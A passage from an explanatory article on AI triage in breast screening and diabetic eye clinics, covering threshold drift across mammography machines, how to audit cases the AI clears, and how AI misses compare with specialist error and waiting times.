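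The change could be larger in breast screening. Based on counts from the first 80,000 women in the MASAI trial, if radiologists stopped reading low-risk mammograms, they would find cancer in about 25 of every 1,000 they read, compared with six now. This could make the work more tiring because more of the images would need careful thought, or less tiring because radiologists would no longer spend hours confirming that nothing is wrong.

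Trainees learn what disease looks like partly by seeing many healthy people, and they would see fewer of them if AI cleared those cases. A hospital could set aside some of the cleared cases for teaching, but this would use some of the saved time. Pay may need to change too. A specialist who earns a flat fee per visit loses income if the quick visits disappear and the remaining ones take longer, while a salaried specialist has a harder day for the same money. B-PRODUCTIVE did not test training or pay.

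### Checking cases that no clinician sees

A badly set AI threshold affects every patient until somebody notices, whereas a tired radiologist may make mistakes for only an afternoon. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that a biased AI could make its mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised".

Thresholds can become unsuitable even if the model doesn't change. In GEMINI, the Aberdeen breast-screening study, a software change on the mammography machines may explain why the share of women flagged rose from 13.0% to 14.6%. The hospital paused further changes to the machines during the study, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, but a screening service eventually has to upgrade its machines.

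*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's AI at two London screening services that did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set the AI's threshold using mammograms from 2016. In 2023, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, well above target. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks, and the shares fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI still ranked mammograms by risk as well as before, so a measure such as AUROC would not have revealed the problem.

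Too few flags are more dangerous than too many when nobody reads the rest. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied one threshold to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine:

| Machine | Share flagged | Cancers the AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 7 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 21 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 35 |

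If the AI had cleared women by itself, it would have saved by far the most reads on the Philips machine but missed a third of the cancers there. That site would have looked the most successful if judged only by workload. A separate threshold for the machine reduced the missed cancers to eight, which was still too many. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may not be suitable for the AI.

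Counting flags takes little work because a computer can do it, but detecting a small change takes time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flag rate from 13.0% to 14.6%, a service would need about 3,600 mammograms, which would take more than six weeks in Aberdeen. Kelly and colleagues found that results also varied a lot from week to week, which would make detection even slower.

A flag count also can't show whether the AI is missing more disease. Checking that requires examining a sample of the people it cleared, and missed disease may be too rare for a small sample to reveal much. In MASAI, radiologists found only six cancers in 30,464 low-risk mammograms. If a service audited the AI by having radiologists read only 10% of those mammograms, the work would take about 50 hours at 59 seconds per read, which the GEMINI paper cites as average. The audit would be expected to find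 less than one missed cancer, so the AI could get much worse before the audit revealed it. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds are a better measure, but they take years to appear.

In Rangpur, about 1.5% of the people the AI cleared had disease. The clinic would have to check about 520 cleared patients to have a good chance of noticing if that share doubled. It cleared six or seven patients a day, so checking 10% of them would take around 800 clinic days to reach that number. If each sampled patient had a full specialist visit, the gain in output would fall from 39% to 33%. Having a grader look only at the photographs would reduce the gain less, but would miss disease that the photographs don't show.

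A weak model can go unnoticed even when clinicians are involved. Sánchez describes a sepsis alert that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had tested it independently. An outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors using this assistive tool saw its alerts every day, but they couldn't tell how often it was wrong by seeing one patient at a time.

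### Missed disease and long waits without AI

Clinicians also miss disease when they work without AI. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, put radiologists' error rate at 3% to 6%. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 British women for 39 months after a mammogram and counted every cancer found, including those found at the next screening. The first human reader had flagged 43.7% of these cancers, and the AI would have flagged 54.1%. Some of the unflagged cancers were probably impossible to see at the time.

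The AI missed five patients at the eye clinic. A fair comparison would need the number that specialists would have missed among the same people, which B-PRODUCTIVE did not measure. Abramoff and colleagues say the software was more accurate than specialists in American studies. This may well be true, but several of them have a stake in the software.

Having a specialist see every patient also makes other people wait. On the 51 intervention days, the clinic saw five or six more diabetes patients from outside the trial per day than on control days, or about 300 more in total. Many had symptoms or known eye disease. If one in 60 of these extra patients had disease as serious as the five cases the AI missed, and would otherwise have gone without care, the benefit would have matched the harm from those misses.

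One in 60 seems a modest requirement for a retina clinic, but some of these patients might have been seen on another day anyway, and the number of treatments scheduled did not rise. The risk and the benefit also fell on different people. Patients the AI cleared had a quicker visit and a small chance of a missed diagnosis, while the freed appointments went mostly to patients the AI wasn't allowed to assess.
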